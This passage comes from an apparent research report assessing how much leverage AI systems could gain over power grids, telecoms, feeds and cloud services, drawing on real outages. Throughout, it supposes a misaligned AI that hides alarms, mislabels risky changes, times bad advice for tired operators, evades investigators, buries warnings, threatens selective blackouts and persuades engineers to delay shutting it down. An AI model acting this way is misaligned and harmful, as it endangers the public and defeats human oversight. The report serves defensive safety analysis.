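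The collapse took 27 seconds. No operator could have reviewed an AI system's advice in that time, so human approval offers little protection once a cascade has started. People had much longer to make the decisions that came before it. The evening before, a power plant in Andalusia that was due to run all day on 28 April became unavailable. Another plant covered for it overnight, and in the morning the Spanish operator ran security checks and decided that the grid needed no replacement for the rest of the day. ENTSO-E's summary of the causes does not list that decision. But an AI system that made or influenced such decisions could leave the grid with slightly less margin each day while every choice looked reasonable.

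The panel's findings also support more automation. Spanish operators could lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. Operators had disconnected some reactors when the voltage was low during the earlier swings. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use, and staff could not connect the rest in time because they switched them by hand. The German technology site heise, in *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, names the lack of automation as one of the lessons. However, this would not need a general-purpose AI model, because a simple controller, which is easy to test, would connect a reactor when the voltage gets too high.

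### Restoring supply

Engineers re-energised the first Spanish substation, at Hernani near the French border, ten minutes after the collapse, using power from France. Morocco also supplied power, and some plants performed a "black start", starting up without outside electricity. Some of the first attempts failed, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). Portugal's transmission grid was back at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00. By 07:00, Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, had restored 99.95 per cent of demand.

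*Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe*, published by the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, reports that about 60 million people lost power. *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* (Beck Peccoz, 2025) describes the effects from inside ESpanix, an exchange where Spanish internet companies connect their networks. Trains, lifts, traffic lights and card payments stopped immediately. Mobile data lasted about two hours and calls about four. Hospitals, the water supply and most large data centres kept running on backup power.

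Backup generators then became hard to refuel. Petrol stations could not pump fuel and tankers sat in traffic jams, so some generators ran dry. Police escorted one tanker to a public water company. Staff at a small Madrid data centre drained fuel from their own cars and had 20 minutes' worth left when the power returned. If the blackout had lasted three days, many of the services that kept running that afternoon would probably have failed too.

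Explaining the blackout took much longer than ending it. The full report came out almost 11 months later, after what ENTSO-E calls significant difficulties in getting good data from several Spanish companies. None of the causes it lists involves an AI system. But if a misaligned system had contributed to such a blackout through a series of planning decisions, it might have stayed in its role for most of a year while investigators worked. Red Eléctrica keeps a detailed record of its operations, but investigators would need to suspect the AI system before that record would help.

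### Ohio, 2003: a control room without alarms

An AI system may have leverage without permission to operate anything if operators depend on it to tell them what is happening. On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario. The US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the blackout in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

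At 14:14 the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working. The server running it failed at 14:41, and the backup server, which had taken over the stalled program, failed 13 minutes later. With no alarms, the operators assumed nothing was wrong. Between 15:05 and 15:41 three major lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected. Neighbouring companies phoned to report trouble, but the operators trusted their screens. Another important line disconnected at about 16:06, and within roughly seven minutes the collapse had spread across the region.

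The 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada cut off 61,800 MW of demand. The task force concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 MW, or some 2 per cent of the eventual loss, around Cleveland and Akron before 16:06 could have prevented it. The operators had time to do this but did not know they needed to. Some customers waited four days for power, and Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

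An AI system that sorts alarms could recreate the conditions of the 2003 blackout by leaving out the important alarms. A second source of information would help, as phone calls to the operators might have in 2003, but only if operators trust it enough to act when their main screen looks normal.

### Ukraine, 2015: switching by hand

On 23 December 2015 intruders took remote control of systems at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. A US government alert described the incident the following February. The companies restored power within about six hours by sending crews to operate the substation switches by hand, but they lacked full remote control for months afterwards.

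This is the best evidence that people can take a grid back from a hostile controller. The crews could still reach the switches while the intruders controlled the computers. But the case was small. The Iberian blackout affected more than 200 times as many people, and crews restarting a national grid one substation at a time would have to coordinate over telephones that may be running out of battery power. Manual switching also requires enough trained people within driving distance, so a company loses this fallback if it cuts its crews because an AI system has made remote operation reliable.

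### Interruptions and destroyed equipment

In all three blackouts, most of the equipment survived. The relays that helped spread the Iberian collapse also kept it short, because they disconnected generators before high voltage could damage them. Engineers mainly had to restart and reconnect machines that still worked.

Destroyed equipment takes far longer to replace, and large transformers are the clearest example. They move power between transmission lines at different voltages, weigh up to several hundred tonnes, and are usually built to order. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put average delivery times in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks (about two and a half years) for power transformers and 144 weeks (about two and three-quarter years) for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that buyers of large units could wait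 up to four years.

However, a destroyed transformer doesn't always cause a long blackout. In March 2025 a fire at North Hyde substation in west London destroyed one, cut off about 67,000 customers and closed Heathrow airport for most of a day. Engineers reconnected customers through other equipment within a day, long before a replacement could have arrived. Grids have spare capacity for this kind of loss, so blacking out a country for weeks would require damage to many transformers, or something that repeatedly stopped engineers from restarting the grid.

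Protective equipment is especially important. If relays work independently of the AI system, the system can interrupt power but can't easily cause lasting damage. If the system also has permission to change or override the relays, the worst-case outage goes from days to years.

### What AI systems do in grids and plants today

Most known uses of AI in this area are advisory. In July 2025 California's grid operator, CAISO, announced a trial of generative AI software that reads reports of equipment outages and analyses them for control-room staff. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, said in April 2025 that it would use Google's AI tools to speed up its review of applications to connect new power plants.

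*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the most detailed official account. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies, and the nine represent seven countries. Operational technology is the computers that control physical processes in places such as power stations, dams and chemical plants. The guidance places predictive models, which learn patterns from measurements, close to the machinery. They spot failing equipment, forecast maintenance and sometimes help a local controller balance loads. It places language models and agents mostly in business offices, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Its list mixes established and potential uses, so it does not show how common each use is.

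AI systems also control some industrial equipment directly, mainly within narrow limits. In 2022 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa let a learning system run part of a chemical plant's distillation process for 35 days, and the plant's owner later adopted it permanently. Tesla sells software that controls when large grid batteries charge and discharge. These programs can take only a few physical actions, such as adjusting a valve or a battery's output. A misaligned one could do harm, but it could plan much less than an agent that can read manuals, write code and send messages.

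Official accounts probably understate the use of language models. In *SoK*, a survey by Australia's national science agency, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn of "shadow AI", tools that staff use without approval for troubleshooting or writing code. A language model may therefore have written code that runs in a control system, even if the model appears on no diagram of that system. The survey also reports that infrastructure companies are adopting generative and agentic AI faster than methods for checking it are maturing.

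CISA and its partners advise against putting language models in charge of safety. Such systems "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they may invent plausible but false information. The agencies' other recommendations would limit an AI system's leverage directly:

- Companies should limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.
- Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation.
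- Plants should send data out to the AI system instead of giving it lasting access to the control network.
- Contracts with suppliers should let the operator disable AI features.
- Staff should check AI output against other instruments and keep the skills to run equipment by hand.

This guidance is not legally binding, and its protections differ in strength. Sending data only outwards is a strong protection, because even a misaligned system cannot open a switch in a plant it has no connection into. Human approval is weaker. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical transmission company whose AI assistant recommends an unsafe switching action during an emergency, after someone has tampered with the assistant's sources. A tired operator accepts the advice because it looks like normal procedure. A misaligned assistant could give the same advice without any tampering, and could wait until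 the operator was busy.

AI systems may also gain influence outside the control room. A single household solar panel, battery or car charger matters little to the grid, but one company's software may manage a great many of them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explores a hypothetical smart grid, constructed to identify risks, in which AI agents that trade electricity all begin to buy or sell at once. The scenario illustrates how small roles could add up to a large one if similar models filled them. No single grid operator could remove all the systems involved.

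### Would an AI system cut off its own power?

AI systems run on electricity, which gives them a reason not to cause blackouts. A system that shut down a country's grid might also cut power to its own servers and the networks it acts through. The people it still needed for repairs and fuel deliveries would be busy, stranded or cold. How much this protects us depends on where the blackout is, how long it lasts and who controls it.

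Backup generators already keep data centres running through short blackouts. Hohlfeld reports in *When the Lights Went Out* that internet traffic through four large Iberian exchanges fell by 33 to 70 per cent during a national blackout but never stopped, because most core data centres kept running. One data centre lost part of its power hours later when its diesel generators began to fail, which disturbed global internet routing more than the blackout itself had. Backup power can therefore keep an AI system running for hours or perhaps days, though it may still lose its servers in that time.

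Some AI companies also generate electricity on site. xAI, for example, installed gas turbines beside its Colossus data centre in Memphis. Such a site can run without the public grid as long as it receives gas, though parts of the gas network need electricity.

Distance weakens the constraint further. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) reports that the Iberian blackout caused no significant disturbance to the rest of the European power system. Copies of a model in Frankfurt or Virginia would therefore have kept running. In some places, though, internet service depends on another country's grid, and *SPARC* (2026) records disruption as far away as Morocco and Angola. Researchers have barely measured these links, so neither people nor AI systems could be sure which servers would keep running.

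Grid operators already cut off some districts and spare others when power runs short. An AI system with authority over switching might be able to cause a blackout in the same way while keeping its own data centres running. It might also gain more from threatening a blackout than from causing one.

AI systems' dependence on electricity and human labour gives them little reason to avoid short, regional or selective power cuts, but much more reason to avoid a national blackout lasting weeks. A blackout of that kind would hurt people most, but for now it would also be among the most dangerous for the systems that caused it. Generator fuel would run out, spare parts would stop arriving, and the systems would lose the workers who maintain their hardware. Advanced robots and secure power supplies would reduce this danger.

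### How the grid role rates

The role's leverage varies with its permissions, so four versions of it are rated separately below. The ratings are judgements based on the cases above, not measurements.

| Version of the role | Reach | Speed of effect | Replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises a national control room | Very high if operators rely on it | Minutes to hours, because people must act or fail to act | Good while staff can still work without it |
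| Switches lines and directs plants | Very high: a country and most of its other services | Seconds, faster than people can respond | Good for interruptions, usually hours to days; very poor if large equipment is destroyed |
| Sets protection or manages a supplier's devices | High, and may cross company borders | Nothing visible until a disturbance, then seconds | Poor, because engineers must find and check many settings or devices |
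| Controls one industrial plant | Local, though a waterworks may serve a city | Minutes to hours | Good if conventional controls remain in place |

A role with direct control of a power grid scores near the maximum on reach and speed, and its leverage comes mostly from the ability to cut off power. Its main weakness is that power usually returns within days, as it did in Spain, Ohio and Ukraine. This is true only as long as the AI system doesn't control any of the protective equipment that keeps transformers intact, the crews who can work by hand, or the telephones they use to coordinate.

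## Telephone networks, the internet and information platforms

People dealing with almost any emergency, such as engineers restarting a power grid, need to telephone one another. An AI system could gain leverage over communications by helping to carry messages, as telephone companies and internet providers do, or by helping to choose what people see, as search engines, social media feeds and chatbots do.

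A system that carries messages can mainly block communication, because it can stop a call but would struggle to change what the caller says. One that chooses what people see can mainly steer them. Its users keep getting posts and answers, and few can tell what it left out. A carrier can also steer a little, by delaying or dropping particular messages while letting the rest through. Encryption hides the contents of many messages from the carrier, but usually not their destinations.

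### The Rogers outage of 8 July 2022

On 8 July 2022, Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, lost its mobile, home telephone and internet services nationwide, cutting off more than 12 million customers. The outage began at 4:58 a.m. Eastern time and lasted until 7:00 the next day, with services returning gradually. The main public account is Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the CRTC, Canada's telecommunications regulator.

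While Rogers was upgrading its core network, the central equipment that all its traffic passes through, a mistaken change flooded the core routers (devices that direct data through a network) with more information than they could process. The routers began to fail within two minutes. Mobile and fixed-line services shared the core, so neither could serve as a backup for the other. Xona Partners do not call the shared core a design flaw, because many large carriers use one to balance cost and performance.

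Software had helped determine how closely staff checked the change. Rogers had rated the seven-stage upgrade as high-risk, but after the early stages went well, its risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating of the sixth stage to low. Staff therefore did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get more senior approval. Xona Partners do not describe the algorithm as AI, and the error seems to have come simply from giving too much weight to earlier successes. But an AI system in that job would have considerable leverage even without permission to change any router, because it could label a harmful change as low-risk.

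The outage reached well beyond Rogers's own subscribers. Interac, which handles debit card payments and money transfers between Canadian bank accounts, relied on Rogers, as did hospitals, energy companies, transport services and all levels of government. Many Rogers customers could not reach 9-1-1. Phones can often use another carrier for emergency calls, but Rogers's radio masts were still transmitting, so phones did not automatically switch, though some newer ones did find another carrier. Some calls also got through on older 2G and 3G equipment. The number of failed calls is blacked out in the published review, and Rogers has no count of failed 9-1-1 calls from landlines. Its mobile customers also could not receive emergency alerts.

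Rogers's engineers lost service along with its customers. The management network they used to inspect and repair equipment ran over the failed core, so staff had to travel to the routers. Many also used Rogers phones and could not call one another until the company sent SIM cards from other carriers to its remote sites. Engineers could not at first read the routers' error logs, and because they had made several changes that night, they did not know which one to reverse. They took about 14 hours to find the cause.

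News of the outage also travelled slowly. At 6:00, Rogers's technology chief warned his counterparts at Bell and Telus, its main rivals, about possible cyberattacks. Rogers did not notify the 9-1-1 network operators until 8:39, nearly four hours after the mistaken change. The company that distributes Canada's emergency alerts heard about the outage from the media and contacted Rogers at 9:25.

Rogers has since built a separate management network, bought backup connections from other carriers for its operations centre, and protected its core routers against the same overload. According to the CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024), these measures addressed the cause. They would also help against a misaligned AI system that ran the main network, as long as it had no access to the management network. If one AI system ran both networks, engineers could again lose both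 at once.

### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures nationwide for more than four hours on Friday 13 November 2026. Problems began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports instability at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop.

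The FAA kept some of its radio and radar throughout, but controllers could no longer rely on them. Signals came and went, at times on both the primary and the backup lines, according to WSOC-TV's *FAA leader to face Congress*. Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air. Controllers and pilots landed them safely with the equipment that still worked, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Stopping departures was expensive, but it gave the FAA a safe way to wait for repairs. Some services have no such option, including hospitals, because people still have heart attacks while the telephones are down.

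Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said on the day that telecommunications switches had become overloaded with data. Later accounts confirm that data flooded the network, but they disagree about who was responsible:

- L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blamed two incompatible types of router. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports the company's view that a recent switch from copper wire to fibre made the problem worse.
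- FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the trouble went back to a failed installation in Arkansas in October. The technician returned on 13 November, did not realise that a fibre line was faulty, and forced the change through, as WUWM's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) recounts.
- Duffy told senators the next day that L3Harris had configured the router wrongly. He also blamed inadequate monitoring and said that L3Harris had still not handed over its logs, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*.
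- The router's manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, said it believed the device had worked as the installer configured it.

All of them had money or reputation at stake, and Duffy was asking Congress for about $50 billion to modernise air traffic control. The accounts do suggest that, as with the Rogers outage, the job looked routine, because L3Harris had installed the same type of router at least 68 times without trouble.

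Cybernews' *US transport chief reveals reason for national ground stop* (2026) reports that officials found no sign of a cyberattack and ruled out a link with a Microsoft outage that had disrupted organisations worldwide the day before. Some people suspected SMART, an AI planning tool that the FAA was introducing, but its maker denied any connection.

Technicians restored the network within hours, long before anyone could explain the failure. They blocked traffic from two suspect sites and, as a precaution, turned off one function on about 60 similar routers. This is encouraging because people could also suspend a suspect AI system before they had proof against it. But the FAA's technicians suspected the right places and could still reach their equipment, which Rogers's engineers at first could not do. If an AI system had caused the flood while a technician was working in Arkansas, investigators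 would probably have suspected the technician first.

### Why people need communications to respond

When AI systems go wrong in many organisations at once, the operators have to share what they are seeing before they can agree to suspend the systems together. If they cannot call one another, each may spend hours looking for a local fault, or may hesitate to act alone, as the officers do in Singh's account of coups.

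Leverage over communications therefore adds to the leverage of every other role. A telephone outage alone is disruptive and sometimes deadly, but most people can get through a day of it. During a blackout or a banking failure, an outage also slows repairs. A misaligned system could do much of this damage by cutting off only the few hundred people who would organise the response.

When one carrier fails, rival carriers are the best substitute because they already have masts, cables and staff in the same towns. Rogers used rivals' SIM cards during its 2022 outage, and Xona Partners recommends that carriers give critical staff such cards in advance. Rogers has since signed an agreement that covers emergency roaming, which lets its customers reach 9-1-1 through other networks. Xona Partners wants Rogers to test this roaming under the conditions of the 2022 outage, when the masts worked but the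 core network did not.

Having rival carriers helps much less if they fail at the same time. They may buy from the same suppliers, and several could use the same AI model to manage their networks. Even two separate cables can fail together. In September 2025 an outage held up flights at Dallas's two main airports for about five hours. According to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*, an American Airlines executive said the FAA had traced the outage to two cut cables, which disabled the main and backup paths. The FAA said L3Harris had failed to make sure the backups worked.

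Satellite phones and satellite internet avoid most local cables and masts, so they suit control rooms, hospitals and repair crews, but they could not carry a whole country's normal traffic. Messaging apps can replace ordinary calls and texts, but only for people who still have an internet connection. Broadcast radio reaches millions of people on cheap battery-powered sets, though listeners can't reply and the station needs a way to get the news. Most of Rogers's own television and radio stations relied on its network, so they stopped receiving emergency alerts when it failed.

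Meeting in person is the most reliable substitute but also the slowest. A mayor can gather the heads of the local hospital, police and waterworks within an hour. National grid operators and banks cannot meet that quickly unless they have agreed beforehand where to meet. Substitutes therefore work fairly well for essential staff who have prepared, but everyone else would have to rely on the radio and on rumours.

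An AI agent that shut down a national carrier could lose its own access to other companies' systems. That risk is a restraint, but a weaker one if the agent can cut off selected customers instead of the whole network.

### How well AI systems change minds

An AI system that chooses what people see could also try to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

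In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI system or a person who argued for the proposal, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion relative to the comparison group, and how much further the AI systems moved it than the human persuaders did.

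| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still beat these debaters by 4.1 points.

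The AI system's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It sent an average of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinion moved, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims.

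The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI system raised donations by about 21 pence per person over the comparison conversation, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised them by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinion faded. After 5 to 10 months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. These results count against the idea that one conversation with an AI system can permanently change what people believe. But many people talk to the same assistant every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test months of repeated conversations. An assistant might also learn what works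 on a particular user. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study that found tailored messages significantly more persuasive and another that found only small gains.

Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that misaligned AI systems could influence the people who audit them. This influence doesn't always have to last. If an AI system needs an engineer to wait until morning before switching it off, it only has to be convincing for one night. However, the participants were paid volunteers discussing public policy with a stranger. An engineer who already distrusts the system may be much harder to persuade, and can close the chat window.

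### Experiments with social media feeds

A feed influences people through the order in which it shows them posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested this on X with 1,256 volunteers over 10 days. They used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents or support for undemocratic behaviour, then showed some participants more of these posts and others fewer. Participants who saw more felt colder towards the other party, and the posts also made people sadder and angrier. In the version published in 2025, feelings towards the other party moved by about two points on a 100-point scale.

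Larger experiments on Facebook and Instagram found little effect on attitudes. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with the platforms' owner, Meta, to replace some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. In a related experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources by about a third and detected no effect on any of eight measures of attitudes.

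These results are compatible. Piccardi and colleagues changed the amount of one especially provocative kind of post and measured feelings closely related to it. The Facebook experiments made broader changes during an election campaign, when participants also got political news from television, friends and other sources. The results suggest that a feed can shift feelings a little and that political opinions are hard to change within three months.

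A misaligned system could go further than these researchers did. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to running such experiments, covers reordering posts that a platform has already selected. An AI system that ran the platform could choose from everything its users had posted. It could also change everyone's feed at once, whereas in the experiments most participants' friends still had ordinary feeds and could tell them what they had missed.

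All these studies measured opinions or feelings, but in an emergency it may matter more whether people hear the news at all. An AI system that ranks posts could push early reports of strange AI behaviour far down the page. It would not need to change readers' minds about events they didn't know had happened. A personalised feed also makes it harder for people to act together, because someone who sees a warning there can't be sure that anyone else did.

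This kind of steering works best while few people know about a problem. When a problem affects everyone, people hear about it in other ways. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) describes how Regina Harling, waiting at Dallas Fort Worth airport, learned of the ground stop from the news on her phone while the sign in front of her still showed boarding in 16 minutes.

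### What carriers and platforms delegate to AI

Carriers have started to let AI systems act on their networks. In March 2025, Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud announced an agent that looks for performance problems in Deutsche Telekom's mobile network and can correct them. Xona Partners list AI in network automation among the trends that will affect reliability, and recommend software that hides unimportant alarms during a network change. Such software would have helped at Rogers, but if an AI system decided which alarms were unimportant, it could leave engineers as badly informed as the operators in Ohio in 2003. Outsiders can't easily judge how much authority most carriers give AI systems, because companies announce new products much more readily than they publish what their AI systems are allowed to do.

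Platforms have delegated more to AI, and more openly. Machine-learning systems have ranked feeds for over a decade, and generative models are now taking over some of the work. Google said in July 2025 that its AI-written search summaries reached more than two billion people a month. In January 2026, X published code for a feed that ranks posts with a model based on the same design as Grok, xAI's chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, and AI systems write a growing share of social media posts. A person may therefore read a post that one AI system wrote and another selected, then ask a third whether it is true.

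A ranking model that only scores posts cannot send messages or change its own permissions, and it may have no aims beyond its scores. An agent, such as a general-purpose assistant that can search, send messages and remember its users, has many more ways to act.

### Rating carriage and selection

The ratings below are judgements. The carriage ratings are based on real outages, and the selection ratings are based on experiments that tested milder changes than a misaligned system might make.

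| Role | Reach | Speed of effect | Replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directs a national carrier's network | Very high: millions of customers, emergency calls and many other services | Minutes, faster than people can respond | Fair: hours to about a day if engineers have separate access; poor if rival carriers fail too |
| Rates or approves network changes | Very high, but only when someone proposes a harmful change | Nothing visible until the change goes live, then minutes | Good: staff can review changes themselves, though more slowly |
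| Ranks a major feed or search engine | Very high in numbers, but usually weak for each person | Hours for news in an emergency; months or more for opinions | Good once people notice, because a platform can use a simpler ranking |
| Answers questions as a general assistant | High, with a stronger effect on each person | Minutes for a single decision; uncertain for lasting beliefs | Good for people who check other sources; poor for staff who depend on it |

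Carriage gives an AI system more leverage during an emergency, especially one that AI systems have caused elsewhere. Selection gives it less power on any given day, but the system could abuse that power for much longer because a missing post doesn't trigger an alarm. Carriers can reduce the danger from carriage at modest cost by giving key staff phones and management connections that the AI system does not control. Biased selection is harder to protect against because someone outside the platform has to notice what it isn't showing them.

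## Cloud services and data centres

Hospitals, banks and government departments now rent much of their computing from cloud providers. The largest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google. An AI system that helped operate one of these clouds could disrupt thousands of organisations at once. It might also control the computers that run AI systems, including copies of itself.

### What a cloud operator controls

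A cloud operator owns or leases data centres, which are buildings full of servers, with their own cooling, backup power and network connections. Customers usually rent virtual machines, which are simulated computers, and a single server can run many of them. The operator's management software, called the control plane, assigns each virtual machine to a server, starts and stops it, connects it to other machines and checks who is allowed to control it. An AI system with authority over the control plane could stop a hospital's records system without having access to the records.

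AWS (2021) describes an internal network, separate from the one that carries customers' programs, which hosts its monitoring, authorisation services and parts of its control plane. Engineers need the monitoring to see what is going wrong, so an AI system that ran this network could affect both the customers' machines and the engineers' view of them.

Operators divide their clouds into partitions to contain failures. AWS, for example, has regions around the world, each with several groups of data centres, so a fire should affect only one group. Partitions give less protection against faulty software that every partition runs, or against a program with authority over all of them.

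Limits on individual commands also help. In February 2017, an authorised AWS employee trying to remove a few servers from a storage service entered one value incorrectly and removed many more, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017). AWS then changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and cannot go below a safe minimum. A limit like this also restrains an AI system, as long as the system cannot change it.

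### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 and 13 November 2026

Microsoft 365 is a set of office services that includes Exchange Online for email and Teams for chat and meetings. Most Exchange Online users lost access to their mailboxes at 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026, and the disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. Microsoft (2026) published its final report eight days later.

The outage began in the gateway servers, which receive users' requests and pass them to the right service. In July Microsoft had installed a defective fix on these servers. Under some kinds of heavy load, too many tasks queued for the same resource and the server stopped responding, as iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* explains. Microsoft's tests had missed the defect because they concentrated on weaker machines, and the defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores.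 The fix spread worldwide over several weeks and ran for more than three months without problems.

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports the conditions that finally exposed the defect:

- At 01:07 UTC, after a routing problem in the eastern United States, software automatically moved Teams traffic to the gateway that also serves Exchange Online.
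- Nearly 14 per cent of that gateway's capacity was out of service. A Microsoft executive, Charles Lamanna, first blamed an unrelated issue the day before, but the final report attributes it to planned maintenance.
- About 15 hours after the Teams shift, North American traffic reached its daily peak.

Microsoft says the gateway could have coped with all this if the defect had not been there.

Rerouting then spread the failure. Microsoft's software moved users away from failed servers, which normally keeps the service running. But the servers that received the extra traffic had the same defect, and extra load triggered it. If total traffic stays the same and the working servers share it equally, losing a fraction *q* of the servers leaves each remaining one with 1 / (1 − *q*) times its usual load. With 14 per cent of servers out, the rest carry about 16 per cent more than usual, and with 80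 per cent out they carry five times as much. When North American capacity ran out, the software sent traffic to other regions and overloaded servers there too.

At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the North American gateway servers were unresponsive. Microsoft had divided the gateway into thousands of capacity units to contain such failures, but a separate fault stopped the divisions from working.

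Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered early because they could move to Microsoft's second gateway, which had a different design. Exchange Online could not. Lamanna calls the two gateways "independent and heterogeneous", according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Similarly, a spare AI system helps most if it runs on a different model from the main one.

### Why restarting was slow

Microsoft took three hours, until 19:20 UTC, to establish that the problem was missing servers rather than a surge in traffic. Engineers then found that servers failed again soon after restarting, because all the waiting requests reached them at once. Microsoft's automatic recovery tools could not handle a failure this broad, and its usual tools for reversing changes could not quickly undo one made in July.

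Engineers therefore wrote an update that restored the old code. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), they had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and put it back into service. They worked on large groups of servers at a time, sometimes more than half a region. They had reversed the change on part of the capacity by 07:20 the next morning, 15 hours after the outage began.

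Coordinating so many people was difficult too. They exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats, and the diagnostic data was scattered across several systems. In an internal memo, Microsoft vice-president Amanda Silver compared the experience to a "fog of war". Teams chat kept working for most of the outage, whereas the Rogers engineers lost phone service along with the network they were repairing.

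### Hospitals, courts and governments

IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage affected hundreds of hospitals, doctors' practices and community health services in Britain. Some hospitals cancelled operations or went back to paper records, and the outage disrupted urgent referrals, including those for suspected cancer. Staff on Britain's 999 and 111 health lines could not pass on patients' details in the usual way, according to the GMB union, but UA.News' *Microsoft outage affects NHS and UK police* reports that life-threatening calls were unlikely to have been affected. In Toronto, a hospital group declared an infrastructure emergency.

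Vedomosti's *Sky News* (2026) reports that courts in the Philippines and Singapore had problems and that Manchester Crown Court sent its jurors home early. Staff at the US House of Representatives said the outage ended a day of legislative work. Immigration New Zealand paused visa processing. German federal authorities, however, could work normally, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Microsoft-Panne* (2026).

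Some services failed because of a dependency few users would have noticed. Worcestershire County Council's social care portals required users to confirm logins by email, so people could not get in while email was down, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Admits Outage Fix 'Is Not Taking as Expected'* (2026). The council asked people to telephone urgent referrals instead. Many other organisations also switched to the telephone, which would have been impossible if the phone network had failed that day too.

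The cause of the Microsoft outage was hard to see from outside. *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure* (Kehoe, 2026) reports that complaints about Gmail rose to more than 40 times their normal level. Gmail users probably saw their messages to Outlook users bounce and assumed the fault was at their own end. Customers could likewise blame their own systems if a correlated defection began in a cloud.

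Microsoft says neither a cyberattack nor AI caused the outage, and its final report also rules out AI tools. Most of the public evidence comes from Microsoft, which has an interest in how people see its AI products. But its account gives a specific defect, a date and a reason testing missed it, all of which fit the way the failure unfolded. The outage is useful here as evidence of how much a gateway failure can stop, not as an example of AI misbehaviour.

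### The AWS outage of 20 October 2025

In the AWS outage, automated management software itself made the faulty change, according to the company's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). The fault was in AWS's northern Virginia region and involved DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which works like an address book for the internet. AWS keeps the entries current with two kinds of program. A Planner lists the machines that should receive traffic, and three copies of an Enactor install those lists.

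Late on 19 October, one Enactor fell far behind. It had already checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but before it installed that list, another Enactor installed a much newer one. The slow Enactor overwrote the newer list with its own. The faster Enactor then deleted out-of-date lists, including the one now in use. This left DynamoDB's address entry in Virginia empty, and no Enactor could install a replacement.

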